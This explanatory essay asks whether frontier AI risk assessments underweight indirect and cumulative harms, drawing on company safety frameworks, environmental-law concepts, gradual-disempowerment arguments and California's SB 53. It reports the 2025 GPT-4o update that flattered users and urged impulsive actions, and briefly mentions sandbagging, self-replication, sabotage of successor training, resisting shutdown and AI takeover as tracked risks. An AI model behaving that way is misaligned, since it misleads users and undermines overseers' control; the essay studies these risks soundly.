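# Do AI Risk Assessments Underweight Indirect and Cumulative Harms?

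## What the question means and how it can be tested

Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, assess the models' risks before and after release. In a risk assessment, they identify possible harms, estimate how likely and how severe they are, and decide whether they are acceptable. Most companies concentrate on a few dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, where one event could do enormous damage. Critics say this gives too little weight to indirect harms, which reach people through intermediate steps, and cumulative harms, which build up from many small contributions. Testing this claim requires evidence of how large such harms are and how much they count when a company decides whether to release a model.

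### How developers assess a frontier model

An assessment usually starts from a threat scenario, a plausible path from a model to severe harm. In a common one, someone with basic training in biology wants to make a known pathogen, lacks the practical skill, and gets the missing help from a model. The developer then tests whether the model could give that help. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a demanding version of this test in which novices work through a simulation of the key steps, some with the model and some without. The testers then measure how much access to the model raises the success rate.

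The developer compares the result with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which its safety framework requires further safeguards. (A safety framework is the developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and how it responds to worrying results.) Safeguards include training the model to refuse certain requests and tightening security around its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The developer then applies a second threshold by judging whether the model, with its safeguards in place, is safe enough to deploy or train further, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) explains. It then decides whether to release the model and, for major models, publishes a report on its tests, often called a "system card".

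Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. All twelve frameworks provide for safeguards at deployment, nine contain capability thresholds, and nine include conditions for halting a deployment. The most common threat scenarios are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research itself.

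A capability threshold is a stand-in for risk. US aviation rules limit the risk itself: failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with frontier AI, where thresholds describe what a model can do and mostly leave out the likelihood and severity of the resulting harm. It adds that such thresholds are poorly suited to risks that testing a model's performance does not reveal. Developers also tend to accept or reject risks one at a time. According to the paper, criteria for judging the total risk are often absent or implicit, so a model can pass on every item without anyone having assessed the risks together.

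### Direct, indirect, cumulative and diffuse effects

One example is an assistant that gives slightly over-agreeable advice to millions of people, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy. Something close to this happened in late April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind the chatbot ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

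A *direct effect* is one with no intermediate step. Here it is the effect on the user's own judgment. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in an experiment in which 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model over eight rounds. Each person was randomly assigned either a sycophantic model or one that did not simply take their side. Compared with the other group, people who used the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or repair the relationship in other ways. They also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

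An *indirect effect* passes through at least one intermediate person, institution, species or system. For example, a friend who never gets an apology because of a user's conversation with an assistant may never have used the assistant. Cheng and colleagues measured participants' intentions immediately after one conversation, about conflicts they had chosen to be fairly low in stakes, and did not follow the friends. The experiment therefore supports the first link, from the conversation to the user's intentions, while the later links to the friend remain plausible guesses.

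A *cumulative effect* is the combined effect of many actions over time or space, each of which may be minor alone. *Diffuse harm* is harm spread so thinly over many people that no single victim or event reveals its size. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, analyses about 639,000 conversations from different users. About 38,000 asked for personal guidance, and 12% of those concerned relationships. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in a quarter of the relationship conversations, or about 1,100, which is fewer than two in every thousand of all those analysed. At the same rate, a service with 500 million users who each had one conversation a week would produce almost 900,000 such conversations weekly. Most of them would probably do no lasting damage, and nobody outside the conversation would notice any single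 one.

The vocabulary comes from environmental law, where "cumulative" impacts include those of "individually minor but collectively significant actions" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). The US government has since repealed that definition (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021). In *Guidelines for the Assessment of Indirect and Cumulative Impacts*, written for the European Commission, Walker and Johnston (1999) found no agreed definitions and noted that the existing ones overlapped.

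They overlap because "indirect" and "cumulative" answer different questions about the same effect. One concerns the path an effect takes, the other how many contributions it needs. *CEA Principles and Steps*, a guide to environmental practice, accordingly counts both direct and indirect effects within the cumulative total. Over-agreeable advice can produce all four combinations:

| | One contribution is enough | Many contributions add up |
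|---|---|---|
| **Direct** | One flattering reply leaves a user convinced of being right in a quarrel. | Hundreds of flattering replies wear down the same user's ability to take criticism. |
| **Indirect** | The user refuses to apologise, and a friend ends the friendship. | Across millions of users, people who never open the assistant receive fewer apologies and come to expect fewer. |

Developers already put great effort into addressing one kind of indirect harm. Help with a biological weapon belongs in the grid's lower left cell, because the harm passes through the person who makes and uses the weapon. (OpenAI's account uses "direct" in another sense in the phrase "direct harms performed by a malicious user".) The charge of neglect is stronger for the right-hand column, and for long indirect paths along which nobody intends any harm.

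### What it would mean to underweight a harm

An assessment underweights a class of harm when it gives that class a smaller part in tests and decisions than its share of expected harm warrants. Expected harm is the severity of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. Let *H* be the share of expected harm that comes from the indirect and cumulative effects in question, and *W* be their share of assessors' attention or influence on decisions. A *W* well below *H* is evidence of underweighting but not proof, because a harm that testing can do little to reduce may deserve less testing than its size suggests.

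Nobody can observe *H*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that slow harms from AI kill 1,000 people a year, and that the only other danger is a catastrophe that would kill ten million. If the yearly chance of the catastrophe is one in a thousand, its expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year, and slow harms make up 9% of the total. If the chance is one in 100,000, they make up 91%. There is no record of past catastrophes for choosing between those probabilities, so two careful people could disagree this widely about the share.

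Slow harms are also hard to estimate, because doing so requires knowing what would have happened without the model. Anthropic concedes that this cannot be learned from transcripts, which do not show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom the person would have asked instead. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* treats long-term cumulative effects as an essential part of frontier risk assessment, but describes the changes in employment, education and social cognition as still emerging.

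*W* looks easier to measure, since people at the company could in principle count something, but the result depends on whether they count attention to a harm or its power over the decision. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy "for a while", researchers there were studying emotional reliance, and some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. The company had therefore given the problem some attention, but it ran no deployment test for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, though the company also checked answers on subjects such as suicide and health. User trials looked good, and OpenAI released the update, so sycophancy had almost no weight in the decision itself. OpenAI later undertook to let problems of this kind block a launch. Outsiders rarely get such a candid account. They usually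 see published tests, and it is hard to tell from the number of tests which of them could have stopped a release.

### Oversight or division of labour

A missing test isn't necessarily a sign of neglect, because somebody else may be studying the harm. Developers control their own releases but have much less control over the labour market or a society's habits. Many slow harms also can't appear in a test that lasts a few weeks. It may therefore be sensible to base the release decision on sudden, irreversible dangers and leave other harms to other teams, regulators or academic researchers, who can monitor and correct them. The quick withdrawal of the GPT-4o update gives this view only limited support, because the change was abrupt enough for people to notice. A milder version of the same fault might have stayed in place for years.

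Some narrowing of scope is deliberate. *Frontier AI Auditing (2026)*, a proposal for outside scrutiny of AI companies, recommends that auditors concentrate on risks where a company's conduct "can be directly linked to harmful outcomes". Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* names some potentially catastrophic outcomes that the company defers because they need more research before it can measure them rigorously. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from the Singapore AI Safety Institute, also divides the subject, listing the assessment of downstream impacts separately from the evaluation of AI systems.

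A company's stated reason for leaving out a harm helps an outsider tell a division of labour from an oversight. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)* grades companies on whether they justify what they leave out, for example by citing research or naming outside experts who agreed, and it marks one framework down for omitting loss of control and automated AI research without explanation. But a reason is not enough, because somebody must also be studying the omitted harm, and the findings must be able to change a model or its release. OpenAI's research on emotional reliance failed the last condition in April 2025, when it had "not yet become part of the deployment process".

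Anthropic's study of personal guidance did better because its findings reached the people training the model. The researchers used the findings to create new training material, and in a stress test the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, showed half the sycophancy of its predecessor on relationship questions. The company cannot say how much of that drop the new material caused. The International AI Safety Report, a review of the science by independent experts, falls somewhere in between. It covers systemic risks such as those to the labour market, but according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026*, it makes no specific policy recommendations. It can inform a release decision but cannot stop one.

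### What "systematically" adds

Systematic underweighting means that assessors err in the same direction, giving slow harms too little weight, and that something causes them to do so. One missed problem at one company is little evidence of this. If some assessors gave slow harms too much weight and others too little, the errors would be a matter of individual judgment.

Risk assessments may underweight indirect and cumulative harms because assessors focus on what capability tests can score. Assessors may also tend to picture harm as having a single, direct cause. The first version of Anthropic's framework, for example, defined a catastrophe as devastation "directly caused by an AI model". *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) argues that such a definition can miss indirect causes and the combined effect of many models. Anthropic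 has since replaced that version, so the example shows how a definition can skew an assessment but isn't evidence about the company's current policy.

Commercial incentives could have the same effect. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred the model that impaired their judgment, and OpenAI conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (2025)* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A developer that relies on user ratings will tend to catch harms that users dislike immediately but miss harms from behavior they enjoy.

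Similar threat lists across companies are weaker evidence of bias than they seem. Companies copy one another, which would spread a mistake, but their lists would also be similar if biological and cyber risks did account for most of the expected harm.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Some evidence bears on *H*, the size of these harms. Theory can show under what conditions small disruptions could combine into a large one, but not that those conditions hold. Experiments on repeated AI use give more direct evidence, because random assignment separates the effect of the AI from differences between people who choose to use it and people who don't. However, they tend to last weeks and seldom follow anyone other than the users. Observational studies of workplaces, institutions and the environment capture harm at its real scale, but they don't isolate the effect of AI as well, because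 wages or public trust can fall for many reasons at once.

Expert surveys come closest to estimating *H* directly, but experts can share a blind spot. Ecology provides more distant evidence. Ecologists can remove a species from a plot and measure what happens to the others, so they can compare direct and indirect effects in a way that nobody can for a society. Their results can justify looking for large indirect effects elsewhere, but they can't provide a figure for AI.

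Other evidence bears on *W*. Safety frameworks and laws show what companies have promised or are required to do, but their staff may do more or less in practice. Audits of published evaluations show which harms are tested, but they miss unpublished work and usually cannot show which results could have stopped a launch. Environmental review has a longer history, and its assessors have had formal duties to consider cumulative effects. Its record can show whether assessors neglect these effects even when told to study them, and why. That record cannot settle whether AI developers would behave like the sponsors of dams and highways.

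## Theoretical arguments that small AI harms can add up

The general argument comes from economics. In the 1950s, a passenger railway was the only way to reach Ithaca, New York, in any weather. The trains were slow and uncomfortable, so many people drove, flew or took the bus when they could. The line closed in May 1959 for lack of revenue, to the dismay of its commuters. In a 1966 essay quoted in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), the economist Alfred Kahn called this "the tyranny of small decisions". Each traveller had chosen how to make one trip, and Kahn's point was that they might have chosen differently if they had been asked whether the town should keep its railway.

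*Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (Odum, 1982) applied the idea to nature. Almost half of the coastal marshland in Connecticut and Massachusetts disappeared between 1950 and 1970. People converted it in hundreds of small tracts, and nobody decided that half of it should go. The Florida Everglades deteriorated in the same way, as people added drainage canals, roads, retirement villages and wells for Miami one at a time.

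This happens when the contributions push in the same direction, each person's share is too small to influence that person's choice, and nobody with the power to stop the process is responsible for judging the total. The total is a mistake only if people also preferred a different outcome, which is the weakest part of both examples. Odum thought the public would "probably" have supported keeping the marshes but cited no survey. The travellers of Ithaca may have wanted a railway, but not enough to pay for it.

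The argument fits some AI harms better than others. When OpenAI released its over-agreeable update to GPT-4o, one decision changed the replies hundreds of millions of people would get. A developer could in principle weigh the total harm that builds up across the users of its model. Nobody is in that position when harm builds up across many companies' models, or across thousands of employers who each replace a few workers.

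### Twenty safe sources and one broken limit

Suppose a lake can take 100 units of a pollutant before its fish die, and twenty factories each want to discharge 6. An inspector who considers each factory alone would approve all of them, because 6 is well below 100, but together they would discharge 120. The seventeenth factory would take the total from 96 to 102, yet an inspector who looked only at what each factory added would record 6 units for it, the same as for the first.

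Because of the limit, the inspector can't get the right answer by adding up the twenty reports. That would work if every unit killed the same number of fish. But each report can correctly list zero deaths for its factory alone, so the total is zero even though the factories together kill fish.

The rate of recovery matters as much as the limit. Suppose now that the pollutant stays in the lake from year to year, that 6 new units arrive each year, and that the lake clears a fixed fraction *r* of what it holds each year. The amount then approaches 6/*r*. If the lake clears a tenth each year, the level settles at 60 and the fish live. If it clears a twentieth, the level rises toward 120 and passes the limit of 100 in the thirty-fifth year, so both lakes would pass inspection until then.

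Nobody has measured the equivalent quantities for AI. Public trust and independent judgment have no agreed unit of measurement, and nobody knows how much damage they can take or how quickly they recover. It isn't even clear that a faked video and a lost job deplete the same thing.

### Slow routes to an existential catastrophe

Several philosophers and AI researchers have nevertheless applied this reasoning to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity could not recover. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two hypotheses. The *decisive* hypothesis is that an abrupt, large-scale event causes the catastrophe, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. The philosopher Toby Ord describes catastrophe this way, as a "single decisive event rather than any combination of events". The *accumulative* hypothesis is that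 many smaller disruptions weaken society over the years, until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

Besides the trigger, the accumulative hypothesis has four premises: many different AI systems cause local disruptions; these disruptions spread, but only through the parts of society that each system touches; they worsen one another where they meet; and society becomes less able to correct the damage as it grows. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040, when automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, surveillance has eroded trust, and fake content has made rational public debate almost impossible. A cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, distrust hampers the response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

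The story is less gradual than the hypothesis because it includes a sudden disaster. A simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents would be a disaster in any society, and developers already test for the danger of cyberattacks. The years of erosion make the attack more damaging and recovery less likely.

Irreversibility is the hardest premise to defend, because people have rebuilt after past collapses. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and gives COVID-19 as an example. The pandemic is good evidence that a local crisis can quickly become global, but it does little to show that the world could not recover. She leaves open where the critical thresholds lie and how to quantify the risk.

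Kulveit and colleagues put forward the *gradual disempowerment* argument in 2025. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises it as a drift in which AI displaces people from the economy, culture and government until institutions no longer serve human interests. This drift doesn't need a triggering event. The main premise is that states and companies look after people partly because they need their work and cooperation, so a state that could run on AI labour would lose some of that incentive. Each replacement might still make sense for the company or ministry that made it, since those that kept slower and costlier human staff would fall behind. Losing influence in one area would then make it harder for people to keep their influence in the others.

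*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents one version of this argument as a flowchart from capable AI, through widespread use and job losses, to people who cannot afford to live. It places much of the remedy after release, in how society adopts AI and meets people's needs. This gives developers some reason to leave the problem out of their release tests, as long as someone else addresses it.

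In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, Tom Davidson argues that although people would stop earning wages, some would still own capital, and governments could tax AI systems' earnings. He therefore expects power to concentrate among a few humans unless the AI systems are misaligned, pursuing goals people did not intend. He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans by well-aligned AI is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

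The figure is a guess made after a couple of days' reading. Ownership also protects people only while a state enforces it, and owners may not control how AI systems run their businesses. Davidson's objection is strong against the claim that everyone loses power. But most people would lose their influence in his scenario too, so the objection is much weaker against the claim that gradual change could do enormous harm.

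Both arguments depend on harms reinforcing one another. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) examines how this could happen. The model consists of three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms, these harms will interact so that the total damage is much greater than the sum of what each would cause alone, and the total will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

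Bales mainly argues that some harms reduce society's capacity to deal with others. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest that weakens the state. Repeated emergencies can exhaust institutions. For example, COVID-19 left the British health system with little spare capacity at the pandemic's peaks. Rich people can shield themselves from much of the damage, so they have less reason to act. Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what is wrong.

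Interactions can also reduce harm. Bales acknowledges in a footnote that a dramatic AI accident might lead to regulation that prevents other harms, but the paper focuses on interactions that increase harm. Bales aims to show that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to study, in the way that NASA studies how a space mission could fail. The argument doesn't establish how likely the catastrophe is.

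### Why assessors might overlook slow harm

These arguments concern *H*, the share of expected harm that comes from slow and indirect effects. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) is more about *W*, the weight that assessors give these effects. It defines *trajectory neglect* as the underestimation of harms that depend on a history of use, when assessors concentrate on vivid catastrophes, single outputs or identifiable incidents. In the paper's example, a user repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Every reply is sympathetic and contains nothing prohibited. Over many sessions, the assistant learns which explanations the user accepts, and the user finds it harder to consider others. A reviewer who read the replies one at a time might approve them all.

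Li and colleagues give three causes. The first is salience. People can easily picture an engineered epidemic, but a slow loss of confidence in one's own judgment leaves nothing to inspect. The second is the difficulty of attribution. A user who becomes more isolated may be turning to the assistant out of loneliness, growing lonelier because of it, or both. The third is measurement. A test of outputs can have a clear target and a repeatable score, while researchers studying people over time must decide which outcome to track, for how long and against what baseline. The study's average may also hide harm to a small group.

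All three difficulties would exist even if slow harms were trivial. Investigators may find no evidence of a harm because it is hard to detect or because it doesn't exist, so the thesis gives a reason to investigate but doesn't predict what they will find. Li and colleagues are careful not to overstate it. They don't rank accumulative risks above existential ones, and they mention studies in which people felt less lonely for a while after using an AI companion. Their firmest point is the narrower claim that a sample of acceptable replies isn't evidence that a system is safe for sustained use.

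### Whether sudden catastrophe outweighs everything else

Assessors may focus on sudden catastrophes because these account for most of the expected harm, rather than because they are vivid. For example, a 1% yearly chance of an event that kills 10 million people amounts to 100,000 expected deaths a year. To match that, a diffuse harm to a billion users would have to kill one in every 10,000 of them each year, which is a high rate for something as mild as over-agreeable advice.

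The 1% chance is only an illustration, and a smaller chance would proportionally reduce the diffuse harm needed to match the catastrophe's expected harm. Diffuse harms also don't have to kill anyone to add up to that much. If each death in the catastrophe took away 40 years of healthy life, 100,000 expected deaths would come to 4 million lost years, or about a day and a half for each of a billion users. Whether a billion people each losing a day and a half is as bad as 100,000 people dying is a moral question.

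The comparison changes when the catastrophe is extinction. A 1% yearly chance of killing 8 billion people means 80 million expected deaths a year. To match that at the same exchange rate, a diffuse harm would have to take more than three years of healthy life from each of a billion users every year, which is impossible. For people who take a risk of that size seriously, slow harms can matter as much only if they too could lead to an existential catastrophe. For them, the case for giving slow harms similar weight therefore depends on the accumulative and polycrisis arguments, which are also the most speculative.

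But the calculation treats slow and sudden harms as separate. Suppose that years of declining trust and weakening government raised the chance of the first catastrophe from 1% to 2%. The decline would then account for 100,000 expected deaths a year without directly killing anyone. Bales makes this connection for an AI takeover. In a society already in crisis, AI systems might hold more power from the start, and institutions would be slower to recognise the danger and agree on a response. An assessor who counted all the resulting deaths under "sudden catastrophe" would underestimate *H*.

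Timing is another reason to put sudden dangers first. Davidson argues that an AI takeover or coup might be too late to stop by the time it became apparent, whereas people can study a gradual problem as it develops and respond with better knowledge and better AI. This could justify giving slow harms less attention now, even if they were just as large. But it assumes that somebody is monitoring the slow harm and that the damage is still reversible when they notice it. The second assumption may not hold, as in the case of the Everglades, whose degradation Odum could not see anyone reversing in 1982.

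### Cancellation, adaptation and long causal chains

Small effects can cancel out instead of adding up. Suppose a million conversations each push public opinion one unit up or down. If the directions are independent and equally likely, the typical net change is about 1,000 units, the square root of a million. But if a fault in the model makes 50.5% of the pushes go up and 49.5% go down, the expected change is 10,000 units. The objection that small effects cancel out is therefore strong when errors are independent, but weak when a single model has the same slight bias in every conversation. Effects that travel by different routes through a network can also oppose one another.

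Jedlička objects that Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues, consider only feedback that reinforces harm and leave out the feedback that slows it when people notice a problem, organise and resist. For example, English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and in 2023 American screenwriters demanded protective rules on the use of AI. Differences between countries also make a uniform worldwide decline less likely. The European Union, for instance, has stronger employment protections than the United States and may absorb job losses better.

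In the lake analogy, this claim means that society clears the pollutant quickly. The history is only partly reassuring because, as Jedlička concedes, the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Jedlička also expects resistance to AI to bring serious conflict, so adaptation might replace a slow harm with a sudden one. Kasirzadeh's fourth premise is that the ability to recover declines as damage accumulates. Examples of societies that recovered from earlier technologies don't test that premise unless those societies had first suffered comparable damage.

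Uncertainty about whether a harm will occur grows with every causal step. If a harm requires five steps, and each has a 90% chance of following from the one before, the chance that all five happen is 59%. If each step has a 50% chance, it is 3%. Two people with these estimates differ less than twofold on each step but almost twentyfold on the outcome. The same arithmetic applies to a biological attack, which also takes several steps, although a developer can test some of those in a laboratory. Having many possible routes to a harm makes it more likely. With ten independent routes at 3% each, the chance that at least one leads to the harm is about a quarter.

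These arguments show that small harms could add up to a very large one, but they do not give a figure for *H*. To estimate it, researchers would have to measure how much harm each use or release adds, how quickly people and institutions recover, and whether a limit exists. The arguments also show that the total harm may be unsafe even if every model passes its individual assessment.

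## What company frameworks and laws count as a risk

Whether anyone adds up that total depends first on which harms assessors are supposed to look for. Companies specify these in their safety frameworks, and legislators do so in legal definitions. These texts are relevant to *W*, the weight assessors give slow and indirect harms, but don't establish *H*, the size of the harms. If a harm falls outside a definition, the company may still study it, but no rule requires the company to delay a release because of it.

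### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most explicit rules for which risks to include. OpenAI tests each major release for dangerous capabilities, which it groups into three Tracked Categories. These are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. A capability becomes a Tracked Category only if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable".

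A risk is *plausible* if OpenAI can identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm. The pathway may be long, so indirect harms can meet this criterion. OpenAI's biological tests, for example, cover five stages, from the first idea for a weapon to its release, and a human attacker has to carry out the plan. The criterion is harder to meet when a harm, such as a decline in public trust, has dozens of possible routes and none stands out.

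To be *measurable*, a risk needs capability tests that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". This requirement is probably the greatest obstacle for cumulative harms, because their size depends heavily on how many people use a model and for how long. Two equally flattering models would get the same score even if one had 500 million users and the other 5,000.

OpenAI counts a harm as *severe* if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Small losses spread across many people can reach that level. If 500 million users each lost $10 a week through slightly worse decisions, together they would lose $260 billion in a year. OpenAI doesn't explain whether an assessor may add up losses like these, or over what period.

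OpenAI counts an outcome as *net new* if nobody could bring it about with existing tools, such as those of 2021, without frontier AI. It also counts an outcome that was previously out of reach at that scale, at that cost or for that kind of actor. People were lonely, misinformed and out of work before 2021, so a model that made these problems somewhat worse would seem not to meet the first condition. A model that flattered half a billion people individually might still qualify because of its scale.

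A harm meets the last criterion if people feel its severe effects immediately or if nobody has a feasible way to remedy them. A slow harm therefore qualifies only if it can't feasibly be remedied, which is hard to know in time. In the example of the slowly clearing lake, the fish were alive for 34 years, and an inspector would have had to predict the damage to call it irremediable.

A risk has to meet all five criteria. None of them rules out slow harms by itself, but for several of them, it is doubtful that slow harms qualify.

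OpenAI's treatment of self-improvement suggests that speed and measurability matter more as criteria than how directly the harm occurs. Faster AI research doesn't hurt anyone directly, but OpenAI worries that new capabilities and dangers could appear faster than its staff can oversee them, with "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences". This path to harm is hardly better worked out than the one in the gradual disempowerment argument. However, OpenAI can measure the pace of its own research against 2024, and the change could be sudden.

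OpenAI has a second list, called Research Categories, for capabilities that don't yet meet the criteria but could "cause or contribute to severe harm". The list covers long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance on tests, self-replication, the undermining of safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. It includes no slow social harms. This omission is more significant than the same omission from the first list, because OpenAI created the second list partly for risks it cannot yet measure rigorously.

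The company says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks get "attention commensurate with their magnitude", and that its other safety work deals with many lesser harms. The principle is sound, but it supports this list only if sudden dangers account for most of the expected harm, which is the point in dispute.

OpenAI's framework also limits which releases need testing. It applies to new or updated models with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold that existing safeguards don't cover. It includes small updates if they bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability. The over-agreeable GPT-4o update of April 2025 changed the model's manner much more than its abilities, so the framework probably would not have applied to it.

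### The removal of persuasion

OpenAI dropped persuasion as a tracked category on 15 April 2025, less than two weeks before that update. The company argued that many of the problems call for solutions "at a systemic or societal level" and that persuasion did not meet its criteria, but it did not specify which criterion persuasion failed. Persuasion was at least partly measurable, since OpenAI had been assessing it before releases, though those tests may not have tracked severe harm closely enough.

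The work moved elsewhere in the company. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI would rely on its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It also supported technical standards and state laws for tracing the origin of AI-generated content. These measures may reduce harm, but none of them is a test that a model must pass before release.

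Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected outside experts' reactions in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights manipulated media, called the change a mistake given the models' growing persuasive power. Courtney Radsch, a technology policy researcher, objected that the decision ignored context, since persuasion could be especially dangerous to children or to people living under authoritarian governments. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies demoting a risk just as their models were getting closer to posing it.

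An anonymous safety researcher from outside OpenAI defended the decision because he thought persuasion was hard to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than help with a weapon. The second point is a good one. Goldman and Kahn note that researchers at Cornell and MIT found that conversations with a chatbot could lead people to question conspiracy theories, so a model that scores high on a persuasion test might do good or harm. The critics gave reasons to expect harm but no estimate that would place it above OpenAI's severity threshold.

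Later work by Google weakens the claim that testing is too hard. Google DeepMind (2026) described experiments in which researchers recorded people's attitudes, randomly assigned them to one of two kinds of AI conversation or to a comparison group without AI, and then measured their attitudes and behaviour again. A developer could run such a study before release. It would show how a conversation affects a person's beliefs, but not the combined effect of millions of conversations on an election.

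### How manipulation came back

The law brought manipulation back into OpenAI's formal assessments. In May 2026 the company published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets its legal duties in California and the European Union, while keeping the first as the basis of its own approach (OpenAI, 2026). The new framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and "harmful manipulation", which means the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns.

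OpenAI treats manipulation less strictly than the other three risks. For those, it estimates the probability and severity of harm and sorts models into tiers of increasing danger. For manipulation, it has no tiers, describes its approach as "exploratory", and prefers monitoring models after release to testing them beforehand. Without tiers, OpenAI has not defined a result that would lead it to withhold a model because of manipulation.

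Monitoring suits influence operations, because investigators can recognise a network of fake accounts only once it is active, but it is less suited to a model's effect on an individual user, which an experiment can detect in advance. The definition of manipulation is also about strategy. Nobody at OpenAI designed the GPT-4o update as a campaign to distort behaviour, so a repeat of that episode might not count as manipulation.

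OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) announced that the company would revise its Preparedness Framework in response to a security incident and early evidence that a coming model might reach the highest cyber threshold. The planned changes concern monitoring, alignment and security during training. The plan did not cover slow social harms.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

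Anthropic's definition of catastrophe has changed a good deal since 2023. The first version covered only devastation that an AI model directly caused, that would not have happened without the model, and that was on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. Kasirzadeh criticised this wording in 2024 and gave examples of indirect routes to catastrophe, including an international AI arms race and misinformation that gradually destroys trust in democratic institutions. She suggested that companies simulate long causal chains and interactions between models, but conceded that such predictions would be very hard to make and shouldn't be the only safeguard.

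Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect in July, no longer includes any of the three conditions in its definition of "catastrophic risk". The term now has its plain meaning, and the policy gives existential threats and "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. Taken literally, this definition would include the accumulative catastrophe that Kasirzadeh describes.

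The four thresholds that call for stronger safeguards are narrower. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. The third concerns AI systems that could carry out sabotage leading to "substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe", and the fourth concerns systems that could automate research in fields such as weapons development or AI itself. The sabotage threshold covers indirect harm, since an AI system might corrupt the training of its successor years before anything visible went wrong. But sabotage is still a wrongful act by an identifiable system, and none of the four thresholds covers a slow decline caused by ordinary, permitted uses.

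Anthropic recognises one form of accumulation: it treats the overall risk as the result of many developers' decisions. Every three to six months, it also publishes a report that covers all its public models and assesses the overall risk. Such a report could in principle track harm that builds up between releases and that tests of each new model would miss.

No recent version of Anthropic's scaling policy, including the 2026 one, sets a threshold for persuasion. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) left it out as "not yet sufficiently understood". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that the company published a separate framework in December 2025 to comply with California's law. Anthropic said that framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage and loss of control. The company leaves other harms to its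 usage rules and its research on societal impacts, which produced the study of personal guidance described earlier.

Google added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts. Version 3.1, published in April 2026, still includes the category alongside weapons, cyberattacks, and risks from automated AI research and misalignment, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

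Google's definition can include gradual change in many people's beliefs, so it comes closer than the others to covering cumulative harm, but it still requires misuse. Google also calls the threshold exploratory, and Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened its definitions to identify the "critical threats" that most need strict control.

### Definitions in law

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader measure in 2024 and then convened a group of experts to propose a policy for frontier models. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in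 property damage, "arising from a single incident". The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

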